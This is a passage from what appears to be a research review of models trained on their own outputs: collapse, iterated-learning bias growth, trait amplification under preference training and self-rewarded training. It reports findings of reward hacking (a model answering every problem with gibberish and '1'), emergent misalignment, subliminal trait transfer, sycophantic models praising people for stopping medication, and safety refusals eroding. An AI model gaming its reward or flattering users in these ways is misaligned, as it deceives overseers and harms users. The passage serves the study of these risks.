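Accumulation limits new errors but also preserves old ones. Hardt shows how much of an old error remains by applying his theory of stable signals to language models. He assumes unlimited data and perfect training, so that each model reproduces the mixture of text it learns from. If the latest model wrote a share λ of that mixture and the rest is fresh human text, each round multiplies the model's deviation from human text by λ. This makes λ the loop gain, and after t rounds the deviation is λᵗ times its original size. With 10 percent fresh text (λ = 0.9), removing nine-tenths of a deviation takes 22 rounds.

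In Hardt's analysis, the model does not change when λ is 1, so the loop alone does not cause the loss of variety. The loss must come from finite samples and imperfect training, which the analysis leaves out.

The deviation can still shrink to zero if the share of fresh text falls over time, as long as the sum of the shares grows without limit. If the shares are 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, 1/(t + 1) of the original deviation remains after t rounds. If they are 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on, their sum is finite and the deviation never falls below half its original size.

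If developers keep everything in one growing pool, the deviation shrinks only as a power of t, the number of rounds, and the exponent is the fresh share of each round's additions. Suppose the original pool is as large as one round's additions, and 10 percent of every addition is fresh. About 66 percent of the deviation remains after 100 rounds, and removing nine-tenths of it would take about 15 billion rounds. This slow decline matters mainly when the original pool already contains an unwanted habit, because the model keeps relearning the habit from the old data and reproducing it in the new. If the original pool is good human text, there is hardly any deviation to remove.

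### Gradual losses and sudden ones

Gu and colleagues compared restarted and continual training in loops with no fresh human text. They used OPT-125M, a very small language model, and passages from software documentation. In each of 50 generations, the current model wrote continuations of about 1,000 passages, and the team trained the next model on them. They tested each method once.

To measure variety, they converted the model's answers to a fixed set of prompts into points in a 384-dimensional space, where answers with similar meanings lie close together. They then calculated a logarithmic measure of the volume the points span. The table shows how much this measure has changed since the start.

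| Generation | 1 | 6 | 8 | 11 | 16 | 19 | 20 | 33 | 35 | 42 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restarted | −51 | −135 | −159 | −172 | −169 | −137 | −136 | −167 | −159 | −152 | −151 |
| Continual | −51 | −156 | −483 | −656 | −266 | −580 | −1,223 | −1,674 | −305 | −2,192 | −1,537 |

When each training cycle started from a fresh copy of the original model, variety fell for about eight generations and then levelled off. The restarts plausibly stabilized it. The final loss of variety, 151, is equivalent to shrinking the mean-square spread in every direction to about 67 percent of its original value. A feedback loop in which each generation's loss is 51 plus 0.66 times the previous generation's loss would behave in much the same way and settle at 150.

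Under continual training, the final loss of variety was equivalent to shrinking the spread to about 2 percent of its original size, and much of it came in jumps. Gu and colleagues describe a tipping point, and the drop between generations 19 and 20 does look abrupt. But variety also recovered sharply, especially at generation 35, which would be surprising if the model had moved to a second stable state. Another of the team's measures jumped in the opposite direction at generation 19, which they attribute to the model concentrating on a few templates.

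The gap between the two arrangements is much smaller on a simpler measure, the share of distinct word pairs in the model's text, which fell from 73 to 33 percent under restarted training and from 72 to 25 percent under continual training. The experiment suggests that carrying over the weights makes the loss of variety larger and more erratic, but one run of each arrangement is too few to tell a tipping point from instability in one small model.

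The losses in code models came early. In *When AI Reviews Its Own Code*, Song, Cai and Zhao (2026) had four models write programs and train on them for five rounds, with 5,000 programs and 3,000 training steps per round. The table shows the percentage of basic Python problems from the MBPP+ benchmark that three of the models solved on a single attempt when the team did not filter the programs.

| Round | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
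|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SantaCoder (1.1 billion parameters) | 29.4 | 17.2 | 10.9 | 7.4 | 0.8 | 1.9 |
| StarCoder2 (3 billion) | 49.2 | 29.6 | 26.2 | 21.2 | 17.5 | 17.2 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder (1.5 billion) | 58.2 | 26.7 | 6.6 | 8.2 | 13.2 | 8.2 |

The fourth model, Code Llama, fell from 38.8 to 21.4 percent. In the three models shown, at least two-thirds of the total loss came in the first two rounds. Scores did not hold steady and then drop suddenly, although the decline had to level off eventually because a score cannot fall below zero.

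These scores measure correctness, so they are only indirect evidence about variety. In a check of 500 generated programs, the share that passed an execution test fell from 55 percent after the first round to 35 percent after the fifth, which suggests that the models were also copying their own mistakes. None of the arrangements used human-written code alone, so we can't tell how much of the early damage came from the extra training itself. One sign of narrowing is that StarCoder2's training loss, which measures how hard its training text is to predict, halved between the first and fifth rounds while its test scores fell.

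Adding a little fresh data did not stop the decline. In one comparison, Song and colleagues kept only programs that passed an execution check, and for one of two models they made fresh, verified programs 5 percent of the training data. After five rounds, the model with the fresh programs kept 18 percent of its original score, and the model without them kept 25 percent. Hardt's formula gives a possible reason why the fresh data did so little. With λ = 0.95, a loop still retains 77 percent of a deviation after five rounds, and a real loop also adds new errors each round.

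### Models that learn from one another

Training on text from other models can add variety. Vu and colleagues trained one copy of a language model on science questions and another on school mathematics problems, and trained both on the same collection of books. For up to 15 generations, each copy then trained on a mixture of its original data and text from both copies.

When two copies of Llama 3.2 (1 billion parameters) were trained on a mixture that was half synthetic, each stayed about as good at its own subject and became better at the other's. The science copy never received the human-written mathematics problems, but its prediction loss on them (lower is better) fell from 2.0 to 1.4. Without any synthetic text, the loss rose to 2.5.

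When all the new training data were synthetic, the copies still learned from each other but became worse at their own subjects. The mathematics copy's loss on its own problems rose from 1.2 to 1.9.

The exchange also made the two copies more alike. On a scale where 1 means identical in meaning, the similarity of their answers to science prompts rose from 0.73 to 0.88 in the half-synthetic case, but fell to 0.70 when they exchanged nothing. So each model can become more versatile while the group loses variety, and testing one model at a time would show only the improvement.

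Whether collapse spreads through a larger network depends on which models learn from which. Wu, Zhou and Su (2026), in *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?*, draw each model and data source as a point, with an arrow from every source to every model that learns from it. They define collapse as a model's error becoming much larger than it would have been with the same amount of natural data. They prove, under mild conditions and for a broad class of statistical models, that a model collapses if it receives information from any model that no chain of arrows connects to a stable source.

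One stable source is therefore not always enough to prevent collapse. In one of the paper's examples, a model learns only from itself, so its errors grow without limit. A second model learns from both the first model and a stable source, but it also collapses because a fixed share of its training data contains those growing errors. A model can, however, learn entirely from synthetic text without collapsing if all of its sources lead back to something stable.

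In this theory, a model that never updates counts as a stable source, as a human source can, because its errors do not grow. A whole network could therefore remain stable while copying the faults of one old model.

### Values that a model rarely expresses

None of these experiments measured values, so any claim about how collapse would affect them is an inference. The values most at risk are presumably those that ordinary text rarely expresses.

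Models can lose rare answers to common questions. For example, a model might defend a minority moral view in 2 percent of its answers about eating meat. Small samples could eliminate this view by chance, and low-temperature sampling would push it steadily towards zero. Later models would still discuss the question fluently, but they would express less of the disagreement that exists among people. Rare harmful habits would tend to disappear in the same way, so the effect is not always bad.

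Other values matter only in rare situations. Suppose an AI agent finds evidence in one task out of 100,000 that its employer is hiding a safety fault. A random sample of 100,000 tasks has about a 37 percent chance of containing no such case. Hardt's guarantee does not cover a sample without one, because it requires every relevant context to stay in the training data.

A model can keep a value even if its new training data has no examples of the situation where the value applies. Under restarted training, the original model's behaviour may survive because nothing in the new data contradicts it. Under continual training, the new material may overwrite it, a problem known as catastrophic forgetting. The outcome probably also depends on how general the value is. If the agent reports the fault because it is honest in general, thousands of ordinary conversations may preserve that honesty, but they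 would not support a special rule about safety faults.

Developers can reduce the risk by choosing prompts for synthetic data that cover rare situations more often than they naturally occur. For example, they could generate 10,000 tasks that involve hidden safety faults and check the responses before training on them. But this only helps with situations that the developers think to include.

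## Does a model's trait grow stronger when it is trained on its own outputs?

Random sampling is as likely to weaken a trait as to strengthen it, so a trait grows reliably only if something favours it in every cycle. The learner's own bias may do this. Cognitive scientists study this possibility as iterated learning, in which each learner learns from examples that the previous learner produced. They use it to explain how languages change across generations.

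### Why a chain of learners returns to its own biases

*Language Evolution by Iterated Learning With Bayesian Agents* (Griffiths and Kalish, 2007) analyses a chain of Bayesian learners. Every learner starts with the same prior, which assigns a probability to each hypothesis before the learner sees any evidence. Each learner multiplies the prior probability of each hypothesis by the probability of the observed examples under that hypothesis, then rescales the results to add up to 1. It then adopts one hypothesis and uses it to produce examples for the next learner.

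Suppose a learner can adopt one of two dispositions, flattering or frank. In half of all situations, both lead to the same answer. In the other half, they lead to opposite answers, except that 5 percent of the time a learner slips and gives the answer the other disposition would lead to. Each new learner starts with a 60 percent prior probability on flattery and sees one example. If the example comes from a situation where the dispositions agree, the probability stays at 60 percent. If they disagree, a flattering answer raises it to 97 percent, and a frank answer lowers it to 7 percent.

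Suppose now that each learner picks a disposition at random, using the probabilities it has calculated. If the first learner is frank, the next four learners' chances of being flattering are 36, 50, 56 and 58 percent. If the first is flattering, the chances are 76, 66, 63 and 61 percent. Griffiths and Kalish prove that the chances in such a chain always converge to the prior, which is 60 percent here. Evidence of the first learner's disposition weakens with each copy, while every learner starts from the same prior, which acts much like the stable signal in Hardt's theory.

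Each turn in this example keeps 40 percent of the distance to the prior, so the loop gain is 0.4. With ten examples per learner, the gain would be 0.98 and the distance would take about 44 turns to halve, but the chain would still end at 60 percent. *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution* (2026) similarly says of its fine-tuning experiment that passing on 50,000 passages per generation slows the growth of a bias but does not eliminate it.

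The outcome is more extreme if every learner adopts the more likely disposition. A learner that sees an uninformative example then always becomes flattering. A frank learner has a flattering successor 52.5 percent of the time, while a flattering learner has a frank successor only 2.5 percent of the time, so in the long run about 95 percent of learners are flattering. The result would be the same if the prior for flattery were 51 percent, so a slight bias can become nearly universal.

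In *Bias Amplification in Language Model Evolution*, Ren, Guo and colleagues (2024) apply this harsher version to language models and prove that the chain converges on a single hypothesis at a peak of the shared prior. In one test, a language model repeatedly invented acronyms, using its previous batch as examples, with no change to its weights. Language models favour common words, and this preference grew. Common words reached about 94 percent of later output when they made up 4 of the 20 starting acronyms, and 44 percent when they made up 2.

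The theorem assumes that all learners share one prior and one learning method, each learns only from its predecessor, and the chain can reach any hypothesis from any other. *Eliciting the Priors of Large Language Models using Iterated In-Context Learning* (2024) cautions that neural networks are far from ideal Bayesian learners. Restarted training comes closest to meeting the assumptions, and the original model's tendencies serve as the prior. The theorem does not apply to continual training because the starting point changes.

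For restarted training, the theory therefore predicts growth only in tendencies that the original model already favours. A planted trait that the original model hardly ever shows should fade.

### A political slant in GPT-2

An early experiment, reported in *Bias Amplification* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2024), found growth in a bias that nobody had deliberately introduced. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-2, a small and now very old language model, on 1,518 American political articles, split equally among left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning outlets. They cut each article into blocks of 64 tokens (words or pieces of words) and had the model continue every block for another 64. They then trained the model further on these continuations and repeated this for ten generations, using a separate classifier to measure the continuations' political leaning. The continuations leaned to the right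 even though the human articles were balanced, and the lean increased over the generations.

Wang and colleagues explain that fine-tuning strengthens a bias whenever the weight change that best fits the new data also points in the direction of the bias, which can happen even if the data are balanced. They illustrate this with a curve that they refit repeatedly, each time giving extra weight to values that the previous curve made likely. The true mean is 0.5, and the biased starting curve has a mean of 0.6. With unlimited data, the first three refits would have means of 0.571, 0.583 and 0.591. After the first refit, the bias would therefore grow by smaller and smaller steps, with the mean approaching 0.6 as the curve narrowed.

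The GPT-2 result may also have a simpler cause. In the main runs the model always chose the most likely next token, which reinforces whatever is already common, as it did for the photograph tagger. It is also unclear how well the usual remedies work. The 2024 version of the paper reported that two countermeasures, called Preservation and Accumulation, limited both the bias and model collapse. In the published version, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025) conclude that the bias keeps growing even when collapse is controlled.

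### Planting seven traits

Roe and colleagues ran a much broader test, on Qwen3 and Llama 3 models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. They planted seven traits: sycophancy, misanthropy, misalignment, hopelessness, superstitious optimism (which they call "lucky"), a mystical and effusive tone ("bliss"), and pessimism about Nvidia's stock.

Each run began with a model trained on a small set of examples that displayed the trait. A fresh copy of the original model was then trained on this seeded model's responses to neutral prompts, and the copy wrote the training data for the next cycle. In some runs, the data were replies to people who wanted advice about work, health or everyday decisions. In others, they were documents that continued a neutral opening, such as a headline about a teenager winning a science competition. The document runs simulated, on a small scale, pretraining on a web full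 of model-written text.

Most traits persisted or faded. With 250 or 1,000 replies per cycle, the bliss score stayed roughly constant, and with enough seed examples the trait lasted for at least 20 cycles. This agrees with the theory, in which more data per learner keeps the chain near its starting point for longer.

Growth was rare and sensitive to the amount of training data. Only 12 of 270 document runs met the criterion of a 15-point rise at the fourth cycle or later. Misalignment grew in a Qwen3 model when each cycle used 30 documents, but not with 50. In the reply runs, superstitious optimism grew when the seeded model had learned from 24 examples, but fell almost to zero by the sixth cycle when it had learned from 26.

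Roe and colleagues sized the seed sets so that the seeded models would pass scores of 5, 20, 40, 60 or 80. The cap on the scale could hide growth in the models that started highest, but few of those that started low rose, though they had plenty of room to.

To see whether the growth was repeatable, the team repeated reply runs in which a trait had grown, using new random seeds, which change the sampled responses and the course of training. Superstitious optimism grew in none of the ten repeats of one case, and sycophancy grew in five of the ten repeats of another. The table gives the totals for all the repeated cases.

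| Trait | Grew again, same seeded model | Grew again, seeded model retrained |
|---|---|---|
| Hopelessness | 20 of 30 | 0 of 30 |
| Hopelessness, continual training | 16 of 30 | 0 of 30 |
| Sycophancy | 5 of 40 | 0 of 40 |
| Bliss | 2 of 40 | 1 of 40 |
| Superstitious optimism | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Pessimism about Nvidia | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |

The last column makes growth look more fragile than it was. For hopelessness, increasing the seed examples from 14 to 16 moved the seeded model from the 5-point threshold to the 40-point one. A small difference in training could therefore leave a retrained model without the trait, and many of these runs had nothing to amplify. The middle column is a fairer test, although some decline from the original runs is expected there too, because the team chose the original runs for their growth, which was probably due in part to luck.

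Hopelessness is the hardest trait for the theory to explain. The original models scored between 2 and 5 on it, so their prior was strongly against it, yet it grew again in two-thirds of the repeated runs. A few seed-set sizes led to scores of 83 or more, while neighbouring sizes fell back to the baseline. A loop with two stable states would produce this split if it started near the unstable point between them. Noise in very small training sets could also produce it, and the experiment cannot show which explanation is correct.

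Where traits grew, the models usually became less coherent. The superstitious model ended up writing little but lucky emojis, and a hopeless Llama model repeated apologies. Roe and colleagues regard this as a natural safeguard, because a broken-down model is easy to notice and useless to copy. But the safeguard can fail, since amplified sycophantic models stayed superficially fluent while praising people for stopping their medication.

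### Why preference training compounds

The results changed when Roe and colleagues used direct preference optimization (DPO) on Qwen3 4B. In each cycle, they continued training from the latest weights. The preferred responses came from the latest model and the rejected ones from the original model, as if users always liked the newest version better. Bliss and superstitious optimism grew over a wide range of settings and became extreme in some runs. Misanthropy grew moderately, and misalignment hardly grew at all. Coherence scores mostly stayed high, although sentences were much shorter by the fourth cycle.

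Carrying the weights over does not explain this result on its own, because no trait clearly grew when the team did the same with document training. The DPO runs carried the weights over and also, in every cycle, trained the model to be more like its latest version and less like the original.

A simple model shows why the combination matters. Let x be the difference between the latest model and the original in the log-odds of showing the trait, and suppose one cycle of preference training adds s·x to wherever the model starts. Under continual training the model starts at x, so

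x(next) = x + s·x = (1 + s)·x.

The gain is above 1 for any positive s. Restarted training begins with the trait at 0, so x(next) = s·x, and the trait grows only if s is above 1. A fresh copy trained by imitation at best reproduces x. With a small sample or a short training run, the copy ends up somewhere between the original model and the one it imitates.

The table assumes that the original model shows the trait in 10 percent of responses and the seeded model in 20 percent, and that s is 0.3.

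| Cycle | 0 | 1 | 3 | 5 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continual | 20% | 24% | 40% | 69% | 99% |
| Restarted | 20% | 12% | 10% | 10% | 10% |

The continual row speeds up in the middle, but this is runaway at a constant gain of 1.3, not a jump between stable states.

Restarting eliminated the growth in nearly all of Roe and colleagues' DPO runs. The exception combined a constant learning rate with a large dataset, and even there the scores stopped rising after the second cycle. Restarting should protect less when each cycle trains the model harder. DPO's β setting controls how strongly training holds the model to its reference, and if training on such pairs reached the optimum, s would equal 1/β. The team used β values from 0.025 to 0.4, which would give an s between 2.5 and 40, enough to amplify a trait even with restarts. Their training stayed far short of the optimum, since most runs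 made a single pass over no more than 160 pairs per cycle, so a developer who trained harder could not rely on the same result.

The size of s also depends on how much the preferred and rejected responses differ in the trait, and in ordinary preference data they may differ very little. Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Value Drifts*, tracked the stances that models took on topics such as immigration and abortion. They found that the preferred and rejected answers in standard datasets mostly expressed the same values. DPO on UltraFeedback, a widely used preference dataset, changed the average probability of a supportive, neutral or opposing stance by at most 13 percentage points on the three topics they report in detail. Preference training could reshape the model when they built pairs that differed in values. Roe and colleagues built this kind of contrast into their experiment, so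 it shows what a consistent preference can do but not how often real users supply one.

### When imitation exaggerates

A model trained to imitate data can exaggerate a tendency in that data. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, trained three models on answers to survey questions that divide Americans by party, education or religion. They varied the share of answers that matched one group's majority view from 0 to 100 percent. If 70 percent of the training answers matched that view, a model that copied the mixture would express it 70 percent of the time. On questions covered in training, the models instead expressed the more common view more often than it appeared in the data. This happened after supervised fine-tuning alone and after every combination the team tried of fine-tuning with preference training or reinforcement learning.

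Liu and colleagues did not feed the models' answers back into training. If somebody did, and the next model exaggerated in the same way, the imbalance would grow each cycle until the models gave only one side's view. Their results may be the opposite of Roe and colleagues' because a survey question offers a few fixed options, so a small lead can decide the answer, whereas a mystical tone is only one of many that the original model might write in. The exaggeration that Liu and colleagues found largely disappeared when the models reasoned before answering.

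Once a model had acquired such a preference, a second round of supervised fine-tuning on balanced data restored an even split. DPO on balanced data barely changed the preference, and the most partisan models returned to the middle only when a clear majority of the answers opposed their view. Adding a balanced sample of opinions to a preference-training loop may therefore stop further drift without undoing earlier drift.

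### Traits that pass through unrelated data

Two findings from 2025 show why deleting every training example that displays an unwanted trait can fail to break a feedback loop.

The first is subliminal learning. Cloud and colleagues had a model with a preference for owls write number sequences, then trained another copy of the same base model on them. The copy's preference for owls grew, although the numbers had no visible connection to owls. A likely reason is that the two models began with nearly the same weights. Training the copy to reproduce the numbers moves its weights towards the first model's weights in general, which also strengthens its preference for owls. The effect largely vanished when the two models had different base models.

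In emergent misalignment, a model trained on examples of a narrow undesirable behavior learns a much broader one. Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models to write insecure code without warning the user. The models then gave harmful or hostile answers to questions unrelated to programming. One explanation is that a general disposition to harm people fits the training examples as well as a habit specific to code does, and may be easier to learn.

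Later work has built on both findings. Roe and colleagues induced misalignment by training on risky financial advice and measured it with everyday questions, such as what to do with a wallet found on the ground. Their misalignment runs therefore depend on this broad generalization from financial advice to unrelated situations. Liu and colleagues report that students trained on a teacher's answers to ordinary tasks picked up its value preferences, even though the data contained no explicit opinion questions. This is weaker evidence of a hidden signal than the number-sequence results, because answers to ordinary tasks can contain recognizable hints of a point of view.

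Neither effect makes a trait grow. Both were found in a single step of training, and moving a copy towards its teacher does not carry it past the teacher. But they do raise the loop gain above what one would guess from reading the data, which helps explain how a trait can survive a filter. Subliminal learning should work best when each generation is trained from the same original model, because all generations then share a base. A successor that a developer pretrains from scratch would not share that base.

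### From small models to frontier training

Roe and colleagues' experiments were tiny by a leading laboratory's standards. They used at most a few thousand examples per cycle, trained a small set of added weights instead of the whole model, and included only single-turn prompts. The DPO runs used one model with 4 billion parameters. An AI judge scored answers to 12 questions per trait, so comparisons between cycles are more reliable than the scores themselves. Within the range tested, using ten or a hundred times more examples made little further difference, but Roe and colleagues warn that this may not hold for pretraining.

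The reassuring half of the result probably also holds for pretraining, where fresh human text should lower the gain further. The larger doubt is that the experiments planted tendencies the original models mostly lacked, which are the ones iterated learning predicts will fade. A restarted loop could strengthen tendencies the original model already has, such as favoring common words or agreeing with people, while planted ones disappear.

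The concern that a trait will keep growing applies best to products that developers keep updating on user feedback, as Cursor does with its coding assistant. That feedback may favour the same trait each time, such as sycophancy if users consistently prefer agreeable answers. But real users do not automatically prefer the newest model, and they may tire of a trait once it becomes extreme. Each update would then strengthen the trait less, and the trait would settle at a level that users still tolerate, which could be well above the level that is good for them.

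## What changes when outputs are scored before the model learns from them?

Selecting which outputs a model learns from pushes the feedback loop consistently toward the favored traits, which unbiased sampling does not do. Suppose that 5 percent of a model's replies show a trait, that users or an automatic filter keep those replies 1.2 times as often as others, and that the next model reproduces the kept replies exactly. Each round then multiplies the ratio of replies with the trait to replies without it by 1.2. The ratio starts at 5 to 95, and after 20 rounds it is 38 times as high, or about 2 to 1.

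| Round | 0 | 5 | 10 | 15 | 20 | 25 | 30 | 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share with the trait | 5% | 12% | 25% | 45% | 67% | 83% | 93% | 99% |

The share of replies with the trait rises by about 1 percentage point in the first round, by about 4.5 points a round when it is near 50%, and then slowly again because few replies without the trait remain. Selection is equally strong throughout this S-shaped curve, because the log-odds of the trait rise by ln 1.2, or 0.18, every round. This steady drift has a loop gain of exactly 1, whereas drift under continual DPO can accelerate even when measured in log-odds.

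With 100 sampled replies per round, even this mild preference raises the trait's chance of eventually taking over from 5 percent to roughly 85 percent.

### What repeated selection optimizes

Selection often happens without anyone intending to train a model. The image generator Midjourney offers four pictures for each request, the user enlarges a favourite, and a public dataset called JourneyDB collects the enlarged ones. Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*, analyse what happens when each new model trains on such choices. They assume that a user picks output x from K candidates with a probability proportional to e^r(x), where r(x) is the reward, or how much the user likes x. When K is large, the next model produces x with probability

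p(next)(x) = p(x)·e^r(x) / (the average of e^r over the current model's outputs).

The odds of a feature worth 0.18 in reward therefore grow by a factor of 1.2 each round. They grow more slowly when there are fewer candidates to choose from. While the feature is rare, the factor is about 1.14 with four candidates and 1.09 with two.

Ferbach and colleagues show that, for large K, t rounds of this process give the same result as one run of reinforcement learning from human feedback in which the penalty for leaving the original model has strength 1/t. Twenty rounds of mild selection therefore have the same effect as one run of much stronger optimization, with a penalty of strength 1/20.

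The average of e^r, where r is an output's reward, also provably rises each round by at least an amount proportional to the variance of e^r. Selection works only while outputs differ in reward, and it gradually removes those differences. In the end only the outputs with the highest reward remain, in the same proportions to one another as in the original model, so the only variety left is among outputs that users like equally.

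The team tested this on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. In each round their model generated 50,000 images, and simulated users kept 2,500. When the reward was a classifier's estimate of the probability that an image showed a plane, the model produced almost nothing but planes within ten rounds. In another run the reward was the classifier's confidence in whatever class it chose, so the reward didn't target any particular class. The class proportions still became more and more uneven, presumably because the classifier was more confident about some classes than others.

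Fresh data limits this growth. Suppose the trait appears in 5 percent of fresh text, and selection keeps model outputs with the trait 1.2 times as often as those without it. If half of each round's training data is fresh, the trait settles at 6 percent. It settles at 15 percent if a fifth is fresh, and at 46 percent if a tenth is. This level rises steeply once the model's own output makes up more than five-sixths of the data, because a rare trait would then grow each round even if the fresh data didn't contain it. The rise is still continuous, since each further increase in the trait adds less to the next round than the one before. When Ferbach and colleagues made two-thirds of the data real photographs, the class proportions stayed roughly even, and the average reward rose before levelling off. Fresh data is a weaker defence against hostile users. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially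 Curated Data* (2025) reports that a limited amount of real data did not protect an image model from people who deliberately chose the wrong pictures.

Users' tastes may also follow the model. In *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences*, Wei, Xie and colleagues (2026) move the simulated users' preference slightly towards the model's average output after every round. They prove that if the model trains only on chosen outputs, almost any kind of output can take over permanently, provided it starts with a large enough lead in both the model's outputs and the users' preference. The loop then has many stable states, and which one it reaches depends on its history.

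The experiment gives only limited support for this. Users who initially preferred planes drove the share of planes from about 10 percent to over 95 percent in 20 rounds, and users who initially preferred cats drove the model towards cats. But users' preferences moved only 1 percent of the way towards the model in each round, so fixed preferences would have produced much the same result. When real photographs made up 90 percent of the data, both runs stayed close to an even mix. The experiment is more informative here than the theorem, which at these settings guarantees a single outcome only if chosen outputs make up less than about one ten-billionth of the data.

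### A model that marks its own answers

The score can also come from the model's own outputs. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model specialized in mathematics, without giving it any correct answers. At each step the model wrote 32 solutions to each of 16 problems. The team treated the most common final answer to a problem as correct, gave a reward of 1 to every solution that reached it and 0 to the rest, and updated the weights by reinforcement learning.

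Training on majority votes can work because the majority is often right when an individual attempt is wrong. If a model solves a problem in 40 percent of its attempts and its other answers vary widely, the right answer wins nearly every vote. Training on that answer then makes the model give it more often. With two of the three training sets, 12,000 problems from the MATH collection and 919 from past AIME competitions, the model trained on votes did about as well on unseen competition problems as one trained on the true answers. With all three training sets, its peak accuracy was about double the original model's.

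The third set, DAPO, contains 17,398 harder problems. Accuracy on unseen problems at first rose as fast as it did when the model trained on true answers. It peaked after about 400 to 600 steps, at roughly three-quarters of the final accuracy reached with true answers, and then collapsed, while training on true answers kept improving the model.

The collapse coincided with sudden jumps in the reward and in the model's divergence from the original, which measures how far its output probabilities have moved. After 1,200 steps, the model answered every problem with a string of incoherent text followed by the number 1. This is reward hacking, meaning that the model scored well on the reward without doing what the reward was meant to measure. A larger model, Qwen3-14B-Base, also collapsed on DAPO, and the first model collapsed on MATH when trained for more than two passes through the problems.

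### Why one fixed answer wins

If a fraction q of the solutions to a problem share the most common answer, the average reward is q. The maximum reward is 1, when all 32 solutions agree. A model that solved every problem would get the maximum, but so would a model that always answered "1". Always answering "1" is much easier to learn because the answer doesn't depend on the problem.

The model takes hundreds of steps to converge on the fixed answer because the reward discourages it at first. If 40 percent of the solutions to a problem are correct and 3 percent end in "1", training makes "1" rarer. But on a very hard problem, nearly all 32 answers may differ, so three solutions that end in "1" could win the vote, and training would then make "1" more common. Because the same weights handle every problem, "1" probably becomes slightly more common on other problems too, and so wins more votes.

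This explanation is an inference, but if it is right, training would discourage a behaviour below some threshold and encourage it above that threshold, which is the condition for an abrupt transition in the loop. Selection can reverse direction in this way under majority voting because the score depends on what the model already does. Selection by users with fixed tastes has no such threshold.

The same reward would also do little to help a collapsed model recover. The algorithm compares each solution's reward with the average for the other 31, so when all 32 solutions agree, the difference is zero. The only remaining training signal is a very weak penalty for diverging from the original model. Returning to easier problems should therefore not undo the collapse, an effect known as hysteresis. Switching a collapsed model to easy problems would test this directly.

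### Which remedies work?

Shafayat and colleagues' most informative remedy was to take the majority answers from the original model once, store them, and use them throughout training. Training became much more stable, and the model did about as well as it had at its best with continually updated answers, which had added a risk of collapse. The stored answers contain mistakes, but they give a stable signal because they do not change as the model changes.

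Early stopping worked too. Accuracy peaked at nearly the same step on every test set, so the team could find a good stopping point with true answers to just 1 percent of the DAPO problems. They also trained on only the easiest third of DAPO, identified without true answers by how strongly the original model's solutions agreed. The resulting model did as well as one trained with true answers on the full set, and it did not collapse in three passes. Its reward quickly reached about 0.9, which left little to gain from further agreement. The team cautions that longer training might still have caused a collapse.

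How well majority voting works depends heavily on the model's starting ability. In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026) tested it with 1,024 training problems per subject and found lasting improvement only in models specialized in mathematics. Qwen2.5-3B, a general model, improved on science questions at first but collapsed after 500 steps as its answers converged on a single output. Rewarding a model for its confidence instead of agreement led to collapse in every setting.

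One remedy was to prepare the model before reinforcement learning. Llama 3.2 (3 billion parameters) gained substantially from majority voting after supervised fine-tuning on 43,500 mathematics problems with full written reasoning. Fine-tuning on the same problems with only the final solutions did not help. The gains were largest when the model was first trained on another 52 billion tokens of mathematical text. A better starting point makes the majority right more often, but the same worthless behavior would still maximize the reward.

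Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2025) point out in *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* that a model could score well under majority voting by answering "0" to everything. Their reward instead favours solutions whose intermediate steps already make the final answer likely, and adds a bonus for unusual reasoning. A small Llama model trained this way solved 51.2 percent of a set of MATH problems, compared with 51.8 percent for a standard method that used true answers. By their formulas, though, a model whose reasoning pointed to "0" from the first step would also get the full consistency score, and only the bonus for unusual reasoning would count against it.

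### When the score is sound but incomplete

A reward can be hard to fool and still leave out something important, such as safety. In the Absolute Zero method, a single model writes coding tasks and then learns by solving them. Shao and colleagues tracked a gradual decline in safety in two versions of Qwen2.5-7B trained this way. Every 10 steps, they measured the share of safe responses to HarmBench, a set of harmful requests. Other models that had already been through this kind of training were also less safe than before it on the benchmarks the team used.

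The self-written training data contained nothing explicitly harmful, so a filter for harmful text would have had nothing to remove. Refusals of harmful requests probably declined because the model was rewarded for success at coding tasks and not for refusing. Updates that improve coding may weaken refusals as a side effect, and nothing in the reward corrects this. The steady decline looks more like drift than amplification, since there is no sign that each loss made the next one larger. Comparing models before and after self-training does not separate the effect of self-written tasks from that of coding practice in general.

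After self-training made one model less safe, a short round of safety training raised its share of safe responses only from 59.5 to 62.75 percent, still below the level before self-training. In another experiment, a computer-use agent stopped refusing harmful instructions and avoiding phishing websites after it trained on tasks built around its recent failures.

### Which loops exhaust their own signal?

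Since preference training depends on a contrast between preferred and rejected responses, a trait that spreads to both might eventually stop its own growth.

Scoring outputs before training can spread a trait that the scorer does not favor, if that trait tends to appear in better outputs. In *Alignment Tampering*, Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B to write good replies that mentioned "AI" and poor replies that did not. GPT-4.1 then ranked four replies to each of 5,120 prompts for helpfulness and harmlessness. The team paired the best reply with the worst, trained a reward model on the pairs, and optimized the language model against it. The share of replies that mentioned "AI" rose from 19 percent to 100 percent because the word appeared in the better replies, even though GPT-4.1 chose the reply without "AI" 79 percent of the time when two replies were otherwise similar.

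In each later round, the team took the best model so far, collected rankings of its replies to 2,560 new prompts, and added the new pairs to the old ones. They trained a new reward model on the whole pool, then used it to train the initial model again. The bias rose quickly towards 100 percent in the first three rounds, more slowly in the fourth, and far less in the fifth. The last row of the table follows from the pool sizes.

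| Round | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole pool: both replies mention "AI" | 3% | 34% | 50% | 59% | 65% |
| Whole pool: only the preferred reply does | 41% | 29% | 22% | 18% | 17% |
| New pairs: only the preferred reply does | 41% | 3% | 4% | 2% | 10% |

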